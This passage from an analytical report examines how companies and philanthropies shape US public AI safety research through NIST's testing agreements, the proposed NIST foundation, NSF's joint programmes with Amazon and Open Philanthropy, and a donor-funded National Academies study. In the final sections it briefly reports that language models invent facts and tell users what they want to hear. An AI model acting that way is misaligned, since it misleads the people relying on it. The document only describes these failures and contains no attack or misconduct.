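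The centre's budget is so small that a single private gift could matter a great deal. The $10 million grant that Coefficient Giving approved in twelve days would have equalled the centre's entire appropriation for 2026.

### What companies supply instead of cash

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the centre test models before release and study them afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Officials from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

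Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer may refuse to provide a model, or may provide only the version that customers get. But the centre has some leverage, because companies that take part learn about weaknesses before their customers do and build a relationship with the office that the government has told them to deal with.

It is less clear who controls publication. In May NIST gave the number of evaluations but did not list them or say whether a company could review, delay or block a report. If a result never appears, an outsider could not tell whether it was withheld because it is classified or because the developer found it embarrassing.

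The centre has more freedom with open-weight models, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. It did not need Z.ai's permission when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company released in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed. The public record could therefore contain more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, even if no American company asked NIST to hold anything back.

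NIST also formed a consortium around the original institute. Companies, universities and nonprofits joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract that lets a government laboratory accept a partner's staff, equipment or money but not pay the partner. Members contribute mainly expertise and choose how much of it to share. The law on these agreements lets an agency keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. Of the five decisions set out earlier, the choice of method is the one companies can most easily influence through the consortium, since a developer that helps write a testing guideline can argue for tests its models handle well.

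Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have proposed writing such a consortium into law. As they introduced it, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require NIST's director to consult the members at least once a quarter, but would give them no vote on the centre's work. The director would also have to tell Congress each year what the members had contributed. Members would come from universities, federal laboratories, civil society and companies of all sizes.

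The bill's secrecy rules would probably matter more than the consortium. A company that voluntarily gave the centre information would decide which parts were confidential. Only the company and the centre could see those parts, which would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The director could release aggregated information without identifying details. These rules cover what a company provides and may not cover what the centre's own tests find. But a company could argue that publishing a finding about its unreleased model would reveal confidential material, and the bill gives the director little basis for overruling it.

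Section 104 of the same bill requires NIST and the National Science Foundation to reimburse the Department of Energy for the supercomputers, test facilities and expertise that its national laboratories provide, unless the government waives the requirement. The bill creates no user fee, so companies would not pay for their tests. It also gives NIST no new enforcement powers over developers.

Outside organisations can also contribute people. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the centre has 17 tasks under the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, and is looking for staff through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. A guest researcher works at NIST without being its employee, so an outside employer or sponsor usually pays the salary and can end the arrangement. A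 nonprofit partner might bring its own experts or tests, and can also leave. The call for experts, as Smith describes it, did not specify who would control the publication of joint work.

### The 2023 dispute over outside groups

The institute's plans to work with nonprofits drew criticism from Congress within weeks of its creation. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his order, NIST officials told staff of the House Science Committee that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. The officials did not mention a competition or public notice, a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman said in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. One of the groups was reportedly RAND, which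 had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

Six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director on 14 December, according to the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the members asked how the institute would choose and oversee the organisations it funded. They also doubted the quality of the available research. They wrote that experts disagreed about how to measure AI safety or even define it, and cited a RAND report on biological risks as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

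NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and promised to respond "through the appropriate channels". On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on how to test AI models. WIRED, in an article reposted by AIPressRoom, called the request a step towards transparency but could not establish whether the letter had prompted it. Biden's order had already required NIST to write guidance on such tests, so NIST would probably have made the request anyway. It is unclear whether NIST ever made the two grants.

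The six members complained mostly about procedure and did not show that a donor had chosen the topic of either grant. But procedure affects how much influence a donor can have. Without an open competition, a group funded by philanthropy doesn't have to beat other applicants, and a few NIST officials can adopt its priorities and methods along with its staff. A donor who has never given NIST money may then end up influencing a federal research programme. Competition and peer review reduce this risk but don't remove it, since reviewers from a small field may share the donor's outlook.

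Two of the six, Obernolte and the Michigan Democrat Haley Stevens, later sponsored a bill that would bring private donors much closer to NIST. This is compatible with their earlier objection, which was to private arrangements without rules, because the bill includes some rules.

### The proposed Foundation for Standards and Metrology

The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create an agency foundation for NIST called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). The House Science Committee approved an early version in June 2024 (Brazille 2024, *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House*), but that Congress ended without passing it. Members of both chambers reintroduced it in April 2025 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*).

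The bill does not appear to have become law. Neither chamber appears to have passed it since it was reintroduced, and Roll Call did not list it among the AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) covers most of the points where a donor might gain influence, but leaves several of them to the foundation's own board.

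| Subject | Rule in the bill | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Eleven unpaid voting members from universities, companies, standards bodies, investors, philanthropy and other nonprofits; NIST's director has a seat but no vote | Donors and their employees may serve |
| Gifts | The foundation may seek and accept money or property, including from private entities | No cap on one donor's gift or share of the total |
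| Earmarks | Bylaws must set "appropriate limits" on a donor's power to choose the use or recipient of a gift | The board decides what is appropriate |
| Conflicts of interest | Board members and staff must stay out of any matter that would directly or predictably affect their own, a relative's or a connected organisation's financial interests | Interests that are not financial |
| Reporting | A public annual report must name each source of support and any restriction on its use | The first report may come 18 months after the foundation starts |
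| Outside checks | Annual audits, and an evaluation by the government's chief auditor within five years | Federal rules on open advisory committee meetings do not apply |

The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the first board, if possible from a list drawn up by the National Academies. The board would then fill its own vacancies, replacing each departing member with someone from the same sector. Commerce Department employees could never vote. These rules would protect the foundation from a Secretary who wanted to pack the board, but after the first appointments nobody answerable to voters would choose its members.

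The conflict rule would restrict companies more than philanthropies. A Google employee who owned Google shares would have to leave while the board discussed a benchmark that was likely to affect the company's sales. A philanthropy's programme officer with no personal financial stake could probably stay while the board discussed a project that her employer wanted and had offered to pay for.

The bill protects NIST's findings from donors better than it protects NIST's agenda. Nobody at the foundation could have administrative control over a federal employee, so a donor could not use the foundation to order a NIST scientist to change a result. But the board would decide the foundation's priorities, within NIST's existing programmes, and the foundation could pay for new benchmarks and for fellows to work on them. A donor could therefore exert the mild kind of steering described earlier, by moving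 a favourite test ahead of others that NIST's staff wanted more.

The foundation would also need to please its donors to survive. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it, but the foundation would have to give Congress a plan for supporting itself financially within five years. The annual report would at least let outsiders see which gifts came with restrictions. But under the bill, the foundation would not be a federal agency, so the emails that led to a gift would mostly stay private unless NIST held copies.

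### Speed, hiring and the record of other foundations

The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* argues that a foundation could help with work NIST struggles to do alone because of slow procurement, uncompetitive pay and several years of receiving less from Congress than it requested. A foundation could use private money to run fellowships that compete with company salaries, pay for quick tests of a new model's abilities and offer large prizes for better benchmarks. The Federation thought donors would be interested, and it named Open Philanthropy and Eric and Wendy Schmidt among the large donors to AI work.

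Brazille counted twelve nonprofits similar to the proposed foundation that support other federal agencies, the first from 1959. The CDC Foundation, which Congress authorised in 1992 to support the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 and raised money quickly during the covid-19 pandemic. Senator Chris Coons' office lists four former NIST directors among the endorsers of the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*, along with trade associations, AI policy nonprofits and Google. The centre now tests Google DeepMind's models, so at least one endorser would have a direct interest in how the foundation spent its money on AI.

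The strongest objections also come from the precedents. The Federation cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service review, which covered allegations that the National Football League tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain injury study. The league was funding the study through the foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which also passed alcohol companies' money to a trial of moderate drinking. The review also covered Coca-Cola's gifts to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. In each case the donor had a commercial interest in the results, as would an AI company that paid for a benchmark through a NIST foundation.

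The Federation proposes stricter rules than the Senate bill does. It wants a NIST foundation to tell donors that no gift will buy a specific project focus and that they will have no authority over how projects run. Donors would have to disclose any interest in a project they hoped to fund, and none could remain anonymous in the foundation's reports. The bill also rules out anonymity, because the foundation's annual report must identify every source of support. But it requires only "appropriate limits" on earmarks, and a board under pressure to raise money might set them loosely. If Congress takes the bill up again, tightening that phrase would protect NIST's agenda more than another audit would.

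One argument for the foundation is that it could quickly fund tests of a new model when NIST has no money for them, but the open competition and peer review that the House members asked for in 2023 take months. A foundation could reconcile speed with review by collecting unrestricted money in advance and letting NIST staff choose the urgent projects, provided donors are willing to give without choosing the projects themselves.

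With a foundation, the centre would still depend on developers for unreleased models. It might depend on them more if they also became large donors.

### Changes of administration

The centre's priorities have changed with elections. No known gift preceded the changes of 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the centre before and after the change of president. NIST renegotiated those agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* described the new terms as reflecting Trump administration priorities. The centre's name dropped the word "safety", and its mandate came to include competing with China and resisting foreign regulation. British ministers had narrowed AISI's remit a few months earlier, also without a donor's involvement.

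Some of the centre's earlier agenda survived the change of administration. The centre still convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security set up in November 2024 under Biden. The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted tests for cyber and biological risks, though they disagreed on much else about AI. Philanthropic funders of AI safety also favour these subjects and had paid for research on them before the centre existed. That research may have made the tests easier to adopt, but national security officials had their own reasons to want them.

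Companies may have influenced the administration directly. Any American developer would welcome a federal office instructed to resist burdensome foreign rules, and a company that wanted one had more to gain from lobbying the White House or the Commerce Department than from giving money to NIST. The best evidence of this would be the department's correspondence with developers in the months before June 2025 and the drafts of the testing agreements. Anyone may request these documents under freedom-of-information law, though the department could withhold whatever it accepted as a company's confidential business information.

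## Two research programmes the National Science Foundation ran with donors

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of computing research at universities. Like NIST, it has no foundation to raise private money on its behalf, but it has worked with private partners for years. Two of its joint programmes dealt with the risks of AI. Fairness in AI began in 2019 with Amazon. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems followed in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the foundation Good Ventures. NSF did not let its partners choose the grantees in either programme, and it published the terms in much more detail than Britain's AISI did for the Alignment Project.

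### What Amazon could see and ask for

In *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research*, Amazon's Prem Natarajan (2019) announced that Amazon and NSF were each committing up to $10 million over three years. The first call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, and Amazon paid half.

In that call, NSF (2019) barred Amazon from taking part in the review, watching it or reading the proposals. Amazon learned only how many proposals were submitted, how many organisations applied and how many proposals fell into each rating category. An NSF programme officer picked outside experts, usually three to ten for each proposal, and recommended winners to a division director.

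After NSF chose the winners, it gave Amazon their names, email addresses and budgets, and each team made a separate agreement with Amazon for the company's share of the money. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon’s cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* pointed out that Amazon could negotiate terms before signing. The call gave Amazon no veto over a project, but a team that could not agree on terms might have lost the company's share of its funding.

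Amazon could also require reports, phone calls and site visits, though NSF told the teams to share nothing confidential. Each team had to send someone to two meetings a year. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta said one would be held at Amazon, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only with the team's consent.

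The terms on intellectual property suited a software company. NSF and Amazon both received a free, worldwide licence to any invention from the research. Teams had to release their code under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone build it into a closed product. The call ruled out the GPL and similar licences, which can require a company to share the software it builds on such code. Any exception needed the agreement of both NSF and Amazon. Amazon's competitors could use the same code, so these terms gave the company convenience more than a competitive advantage.

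### What Open Philanthropy could see

The 2023 programme had $20 million to award in two annual rounds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the total, for NSF to pass on to researchers. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gave the donors no licence to inventions and no separate agreement with the grantees. The donors' employees could not join a proposal or write a letter supporting one, but they could observe the review and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed.

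| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planned total | $20 million over three years | $20 million over two years |
| Private share | Half, from Amazon | A quarter, from Open Philanthropy |
| Author of the call | NSF published it; drafters not named | NSF published it; drafters not named |
| Review and award decisions | NSF | NSF |
| What the partner saw before the awards | Counts of proposals, applicants and ratings | Proposals, unsigned reviews and panel summaries |
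| Veto over projects | None, but Amazon signed its own agreement with each team | None |
| Intellectual property | Free licence for Amazon | No licence for the donors |
| Contact with grantees | Reports, meetings and site visits if Amazon wanted them; optional advice and internships | An annual meeting of grantees, which the call did not require the donors to attend; NSF shared project reports |

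Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat in 2019 that Amazon should have just given its money to NSF. Open Philanthropy did roughly that four years later. Its access to proposals was less worrying than Amazon's would have been, because Amazon might have learned how researchers planned to test its products. But an applicant or reviewer who hoped for another Open Philanthropy grant had a reason to keep its opinions in mind. There is no public sign that it tried to sway a panel.

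### Benkler's objection

In May 2019 the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2019), in *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, argued in Nature that companies had too much power over research into their own systems. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported his argument together with NSF's reply. It has four main premises:

1. Companies have gained the power to frame research on how their systems affect society, and on how to judge those effects morally.
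2. Industry money cannot be trusted to fill the gap in public funding without corrupting the process.
3. Companies hold data that independent researchers need to keep them accountable.
4. Growing mistrust of large technology companies, especially among European regulators, gives governments the leverage to demand something better.

Benkler concluded that organisations working on fair AI "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society". He wanted companies to share data with publicly funded researchers and wanted strict limits on industry's role in policy panels. He still called companies' input essential.

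As evidence of framing, Benkler cited Facebook's investment in an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and an ethics board that Google had since abandoned. NSF replied that Amazon would play no part in selecting proposals and that many other agencies and companies had made fairness a priority. Amazon had already said in its launch announcement that NSF would decide the awards independently. Neither statement really answers the concern about framing, because someone has already framed the research by the time reviewers select proposals.

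NSF's better answer to the worry about corruption was that the research would be fundamental and "pre-competitive", meaning too early to give one company an edge, and that the results would be open. Other researchers can check open results for distortion. But NSF's reply did not mention Amazon's right to demand reports and site visits, and none of the safeguards it listed limited that right. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* later found no reason to think that NSF had lost its independence, and none of the grantees contacted for the article had concerns about the selection. However, those grantees had all won funding, and Brookings disclosed that both NSF and Amazon were among its own donors.

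Neither reply addressed data. The call allowed Amazon to offer researchers software and computing, but did not require it to give them access to its own systems.

The fourth premise depends on whether the government would have paid for the research itself. In 2019 NSF faced a proposed cut of more than $1 billion to its budget of about $8.1 billion, which may have made a partner attractive. But Congress approved the full $868 million that NSF requested for AI in 2021, and NSF's half of the fairness programme cost only about $3.3 million a year. NSF could have doubled its share and funded the programme without Amazon. This supports Benkler's view that public money was a realistic alternative.

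Brookings defended the partnership by comparing it with companies choosing and funding academics directly. It argued that if Amazon was going to spend the $10 million on fairness research anyway, it was better for NSF to pick the researchers. That is a good argument for NSF's review, but the partnership did not replace Amazon's own grants. The programme's call for proposals suggested that researchers apply for those grants too, which Weber called "completely bizarre and novel".

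### Who chose the subjects

Both calls carry the partners' logos beside NSF's and neither names its drafters, so it is hard to tell who wrote them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Collaborations for Impact* (2026), a report on a meeting between NSF and philanthropies, describes how the two sides usually look for shared interests and may spend months on a memorandum of understanding before issuing a joint call. The report does not discuss these two programmes, but if they followed that pattern, the partners had a say in choosing the subject.

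NSF was interested in fairness before it worked with Amazon. It had funded 21 exploratory grants on AI and society from 2018, and the 2019 call cited a 2018 workshop on fairness and a 2017 forum that named fairness as a major challenge. So Amazon probably chose a subject that NSF already favoured, though Amazon's money may have made the programme larger or made it start earlier.

The programme's stated purpose is closer to Amazon's commercial interests. According to the call, the research would contribute to AI systems that are "readily accepted" and would lead to "broadened acceptance" of AI, which would benefit Amazon as a seller of AI. Amazon's announcement used nearly the same sentences, but that doesn't show who wrote them first. A study of how to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone fits this purpose, but a study of whether the police should use it at all does not. Each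 project also had to include "computational innovation", and a computer scientist was expected to lead it. These conditions favoured technical remedies over legal or political ones, though NSF's computing directorate might have wanted them anyway.

Some later changes to the call did not favour Amazon. By the last round, NSF (2021) had added face recognition, speech and language as examples of technologies that needed fairness research. Amazon had products in these areas, and researchers had already found that its face recognition software, Rekognition, was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. A company trying to keep academics away from its weaknesses would be unlikely to add face recognition. The 2021 call also allowed Amazon employees to take part only through a primary job elsewhere.

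There is stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy affected NSF's choice of subject. An announcement on the forum LessWrong, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described "a year of negotiation" before the call and said that Open Philanthropy's support was "essential to creating this opportunity". If that is right, NSF would not have run the programme without the gift, which makes it a case of steering. The announcement was thanking the donor, so it may have overstated the donor's importance. NSF's correspondence and drafts would be better evidence.

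Parts of the 2023 call closely match the donor's interest in risks from advanced AI. The failures NSF wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in alignment research. NSF asked for ways to inspect a model's internal logic. It excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at ordinary tasks. The LessWrong announcement described this as ruling out research that speeds up AI progress as a side effect, a common concern among people who fear advanced AI. A commenter replied that the exclusion was narrower and might still allow work that made models more capable.

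NSF's engineers probably had more influence on other parts of the call. Applicants had to define safety for the whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and test it rigorously. Researchers who work on robots and power grids were used to such requirements, but someone studying a language model's goals might have struggled to meet them.

### What the reviewers funded

In October 2023, NSF announced the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, which gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Six dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous systems. Three developed more general methods, such as detecting when a model's input is unlike its training data. Only two plainly concerned generative AI. One was a Harvard project on its near-term and long-term safety, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed to check the safety of AI-generated sequences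 and prevent bias. Open Philanthropy worried mainly about advanced AI, and would probably have funded more projects like Harvard's if it had chosen them alone.

The fairness awards also covered a mix of topics. The first two rounds supported 21 projects. One explored how members of the public could pool data from websites to check whether an algorithm discriminated against them, a method that could be used to investigate Amazon. Another looked for bias in prosecutors' decisions. In 2022 NSF announced a final 13 projects, worth up to $9.5 million. Judging by their titles, three were close to Amazon's business: one on speech recognition, one on machine translation, and one on fair auctions, pricing and marketing. Four concerned medicine, university admissions or juvenile justice, and the other six were mostly about general theory and methods.

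In both programmes, the awards matched the donor's interests less closely than the call for proposals did, partly because of NSF's review. A critic of Amazon could apply without the company finding out, and a researcher whom Open Philanthropy admired still had to impress reviewers it had not picked. But the range of awards also depended on who applied, and the 2023 programme may have leaned towards robots more because of existing academic fields than because of any rule.

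A neutral panel protects the choice among proposals, but it does not set the subject or control who applies. The 2023 call excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, for example, so even an excellent proposal on that topic was ineligible. Weber warned that academics who refused Amazon's money, perhaps because they studied its products, might not apply to a federal programme that otherwise suited them. That would have left a group of applicants friendlier to the company.

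The choice of subject also affects how public money is spent. NSF contributed $10 million alongside Amazon's $10 million, and up to $15 million alongside Open Philanthropy's $5 million. If NSF would otherwise have spent its share on different computing research, each partner redirected at least a dollar of public money for every dollar it gave.

### After the final calls

NSF has archived both programmes. Fairness in AI ended after its planned third round. Todd Leen, one of its directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away" from the subject and would support it through general computer science funding. Brookings warned that fairness research would then have no clear budget line and no combined reporting. Even the programme's spending is hard to trace, because the award figures linked from NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* leave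 out Amazon's share.

Federal politics may also have cut short at least one of the fairness projects. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that NSF terminated more than 380 grants in 2025 as the Trump administration campaigned against diversity programmes. One had supported a computer scientist studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information. That work closely resembles the subject of a 2022 award to the University of Connecticut, "Bias Reduction in Medical Information", though it could be a different project.

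NSF took the last applications for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in January 2024. It announced the first round's winners as a group but does not appear to have done so for the second. Some of the research continues. GrantEngine, a grants database, lists a project on small self-driving cars that is supported by NSF and Open Philanthropy and runs until July 2027.

The research groups AI Now and Data & Society have urged NSF to stop funding research jointly with companies, FedScoop reported. NSF has instead sought more partners. It opened an office for partnerships in 2024, and in September 2025 its officials met leaders from 27 philanthropic organisations. Some of the ideas from that meeting involved joint review, in which NSF and donors would identify promising projects together, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This would give donors a say in choosing among proposals, whereas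 NSF alone made that choice in both of these programmes.

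## A National Academies study of machine learning paid for by one foundation

NSF's reviewers chose among many proposals, which diluted the donors' interests. At the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, a sponsor instead pays for a study in which one committee answers one written question. In October 2025 the Academies published a report on machine learning in cars, power grids, medical robots and other systems that can injure people when they fail. Its only named sponsor was Open Philanthropy.

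Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private body that would advise the nation on science. Academies of engineering and medicine joined it under the same charter in 1964 and 1970. About 6,000 experts a year volunteer for their projects, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. Sponsors cover the costs, and the watchdog group POGO (2021) noted that most of the money came from government.

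### What a sponsor may do at each step

To begin a study, the Academies' staff and members of one of their standing boards negotiate its length, cost and "statement of task" with the sponsor. The statement of task is the written question that the committee must answer. The National Academy of Engineering describes the steps that follow, and the National Academies' *Program Sponsors*, a 2016 guide for funders, explains how sponsors can take part.

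| Step | What the sponsor may do | What the sponsor may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the study | Propose a topic and negotiate the statement of task, schedule and budget | Start a study without the governing board's approval |
| Choosing the committee | Nominate members | Appoint them; the president of the National Academy of Sciences has the final say |
| Gathering information | Brief the committee, normally in an open meeting, and send it documents | Expect its documents to stay private, with few exceptions |
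| Deliberating and drafting | Accept or refuse a substantive change of scope | Attend the closed meetings or read drafts |
| Outside review | Nothing | See the draft or the reviewers' comments |
| Release | Receive the finished report | Suggest changes |

The executive committee of the Academies' governing board has to approve the statement of task. It often asks for changes and occasionally rejects a study that it considers badly framed, so a sponsor can't set the question just by paying for the study. But a sponsor that dislikes the revised question can withdraw before signing, which leaves the study without funding.

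Once the committee starts work, the sponsor has almost no way to influence its conclusions. Outside experts comment on the draft anonymously, and independent monitors check that the committee has responded to the comments. The National Academies release nothing to the sponsor until this review is over.

The same review also keeps the committee to the original question, because reviewers check that a report fully addresses its statement of task and does not go beyond it. If a committee decides halfway through that the sponsor asked about the wrong danger, it can't make a substantive change to the question without approval inside the Academies and the agreement of every sponsor. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* promises "full autonomy" in developing advice. That fairly describes how a committee reaches its findings, but the sponsor has a real say in what the study is about.

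Separate rules cover the people on the committee. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) bars anyone who has, or whose employer has, a financial interest that the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect. Investments worth less than $15,000 don't count. The Academies may make an exception if they can't find a suitable expert without a conflict, but they must disclose it on their website and in the report.

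Members must also disclose other relevant ties from the past five years, including ties to an organisation that has taken a public position on a central issue. This matters for philanthropies, which may have strong views but no financial stake. A sponsor's employee may join the committee only if she has unique expertise, plays no part in the sponsor's decisions about the subject, and would not compromise the committee's independence or appear to compromise it.

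Federal law adds some protections, mainly for studies that the government commissions. Congress added section 15 to the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997, and it now appears in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. The section forbids agencies to use advice from an Academies committee that an agency or federal official controlled. The Academies must also publish the members' names and biographies, invite public comment on them, hold information-gathering meetings in public, summarise closed meetings and name the reviewers afterwards. The public has 20 days to comment on a provisional committee, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*.

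These conditions apply to advice that a committee developed "under an agreement with an agency". A study that only a foundation pays for involves no such agreement, so section 15 does not appear to cover it. The law also prohibits control by the government but does not mention control by a private sponsor. The Academies can follow the same steps voluntarily, and the machine learning report names its reviewers and the people who briefed the committee. But in a privately funded study these protections depend on the Academies' own policies, which they can change without approval from Congress.

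### A question that cost $309,441

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $309,441 for the study, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The National Academies' web page for the project, *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications*, lists no other sponsor. OpenAI's gift to Britain's Alignment Project was more than twenty times as large, but it only added to an existing fund. Without Open Philanthropy, the Academies would have had to find another sponsor or drop the study.

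This is probably steering in the mild sense, since the gift added a study to the Academies' agenda. It is less clear that the study was the donor's idea, because the Academies' computing board may have wanted one and sought funding for it. Early drafts of the statement of task could settle this, but the Academies are a private body and would not normally have to release them.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes the final statement of task. The committee was to explore how far people can trust machine learning, "especially very large or complex models", in safety-critical applications. The statement's eight questions included how to test a system that contains a black-box model, how today's models compare in robustness with certified systems, and how to monitor a system as it runs so that it can fail safely.

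Another question was what research investments would complement existing work. The answer would be useful to any foundation that funds research, and also to NSF, which was negotiating the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the same donor at about the same time.

The statement also let the committee publish findings and conclusions but not recommendations, so it could not tell Congress or an agency what to do. Open Philanthropy may have wanted to avoid appearing to buy policy advice, or the Academies may have thought that a research agenda did not need recommendations. Either way, the limit reduced the influence the sponsor could have on policy and made the report easier for policymakers to ignore.

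Ten people finished the study, after an eleventh resigned in July 2024. Eight came from universities. The other two were Robert Griffin, who directs product safety at IBM, and Ashley Llorens, a vice president at Microsoft Research. The front matter and the National Academies' biographies of the members don't mention a conflict of interest. The Academies may have reasoned that a general research agenda would not "directly and predictably" affect either company's profits. That is a sensible reading of the conflict-of-interest rule, but the rule is narrow. Microsoft sells machine learning, and a research agenda can influence which of its weaknesses public money is used to investigate.

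Company employees also sat on the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, the standing board for this subject. When the report appeared, the board's eleven members included people from Microsoft, Nvidia and the medical device maker Medtronic, according to the National Academies. Members of such boards help negotiate statements of task, so companies could have influenced what the study was asked as well as what it concluded, though there is no sign that they did.

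Nobody on the committee worked for the sponsor, Open Philanthropy, but the National Academies list Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser among the 15 people who briefed the committee. Others included Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, two people from Microsoft, and four officials from federal research and standards agencies. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who has written about the risks of self-driving cars, also spoke, as did Zico Kolter, who later advised Britain's Alignment Project. The list gives no dates or summaries, so it doesn't show whether Muehlhauser explained the donor's interests or argued for particular conclusions.

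### What the committee did with the question

The question put to the committee emphasised large, opaque models, but the committee wrote a report mostly about machines. It defined safety as protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm. It concentrated on vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots.

The study's main finding was that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. For example, the best image recognition system the National Academies cite labels 97 percent of images correctly on a standard test, but safety-critical systems are commonly required to make no more than one error in a billion. The image system's error rate is about 30 million times that limit, and the committee did not think existing machine learning methods could close the gap alone.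 Engineers would have to add safeguards, such as radar that still works when a camera fails to recognise an object. They could also use models that reliably estimate their own uncertainty, so that a car could slow down when the uncertainty was high.

Open Philanthropy would have welcomed much of this. Several of the ten research gaps the National Academies identified overlap with the work of alignment researchers. For example, the committee wanted better ways to explain a model's predictions, verify its behaviour and detect when it has learned a misleading shortcut. It also complained that machine learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks".

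But a committee of safety engineers would probably have reached most of these conclusions whoever paid for the study. The National Academies explain that safety engineers were already sceptical of AI models, and that some safety standards explicitly forbade certain uses of machine learning. The overlap is better evidence that Open Philanthropy picked a sympathetic field than that it changed the committee's mind.

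The report also departs from the sponsor's interests. A box in the summary distinguishes the study from "AI safety" in the broader sense, which the committee considered less well defined. It lists concerns that the public associates with the term, including privacy, security, fairness, economic inequality and ethics. The committee said it was leaving these wider concerns out of the study, not dismissing them. The list doesn't mention losing control of an advanced AI system, one of the main fears behind Open Philanthropy's programme. A sponsor that controlled the text would be unlikely to have approved a description of AI safety that omitted one of its main fears.

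The report gives large language models relatively little space, although its statement of task singled out very large models. The committee judged that these language models were not yet ready for safety-critical use, and that it was not feasible to scale existing verification methods to give meaningful guarantees about them. It discussed their tendency to invent facts and tell users what they want to hear, but only as obstacles to using them in physical systems.

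One passage may conflict with the sponsor's wishes. In the first chapter, the committee called for a "bold effort" to integrate AI into many applications in the physical world, and described this as a national priority. It wanted safety built into that effort, but it also hoped for "a fundamentally new level of capabilities". Many people who fear advanced AI would rather slow such progress, and the donor's programme with NSF had excluded some research of that kind. Several committee members work on robots and control systems, so the call fits their professional interests better than the donor's. It also comes close to a recommendation, which the statement of task had ruled out.

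As with the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, the donor got a subject onto a public body's agenda, and specialists then steered it towards their own work. That limits what a donor can buy, but the result isn't neutral. A committee with more language model researchers might have focused on chatbots and agents, and found just as much to criticise.

The study was also slow. The report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, but the National Academies did not release it until 22 October 2025, about three years after the grant. A donor who wanted to influence decisions about the newest models could have got an answer faster elsewhere.

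### Government sponsors have interests too

Federal agencies sponsored several of the Academies' other recent AI studies. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a study for the Department of the Air Force. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sponsored a 2024 report on facial recognition, and Congress told NSF to commission a study of AI and the workforce.

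These sponsors have their own interests. The Air Force wants AI it can use, so it is more likely to ask how to test such systems than whether to buy them. But section 15 covers studies that agencies commission, and agencies answer to Congress for the questions they ask, while a foundation answers to its board.

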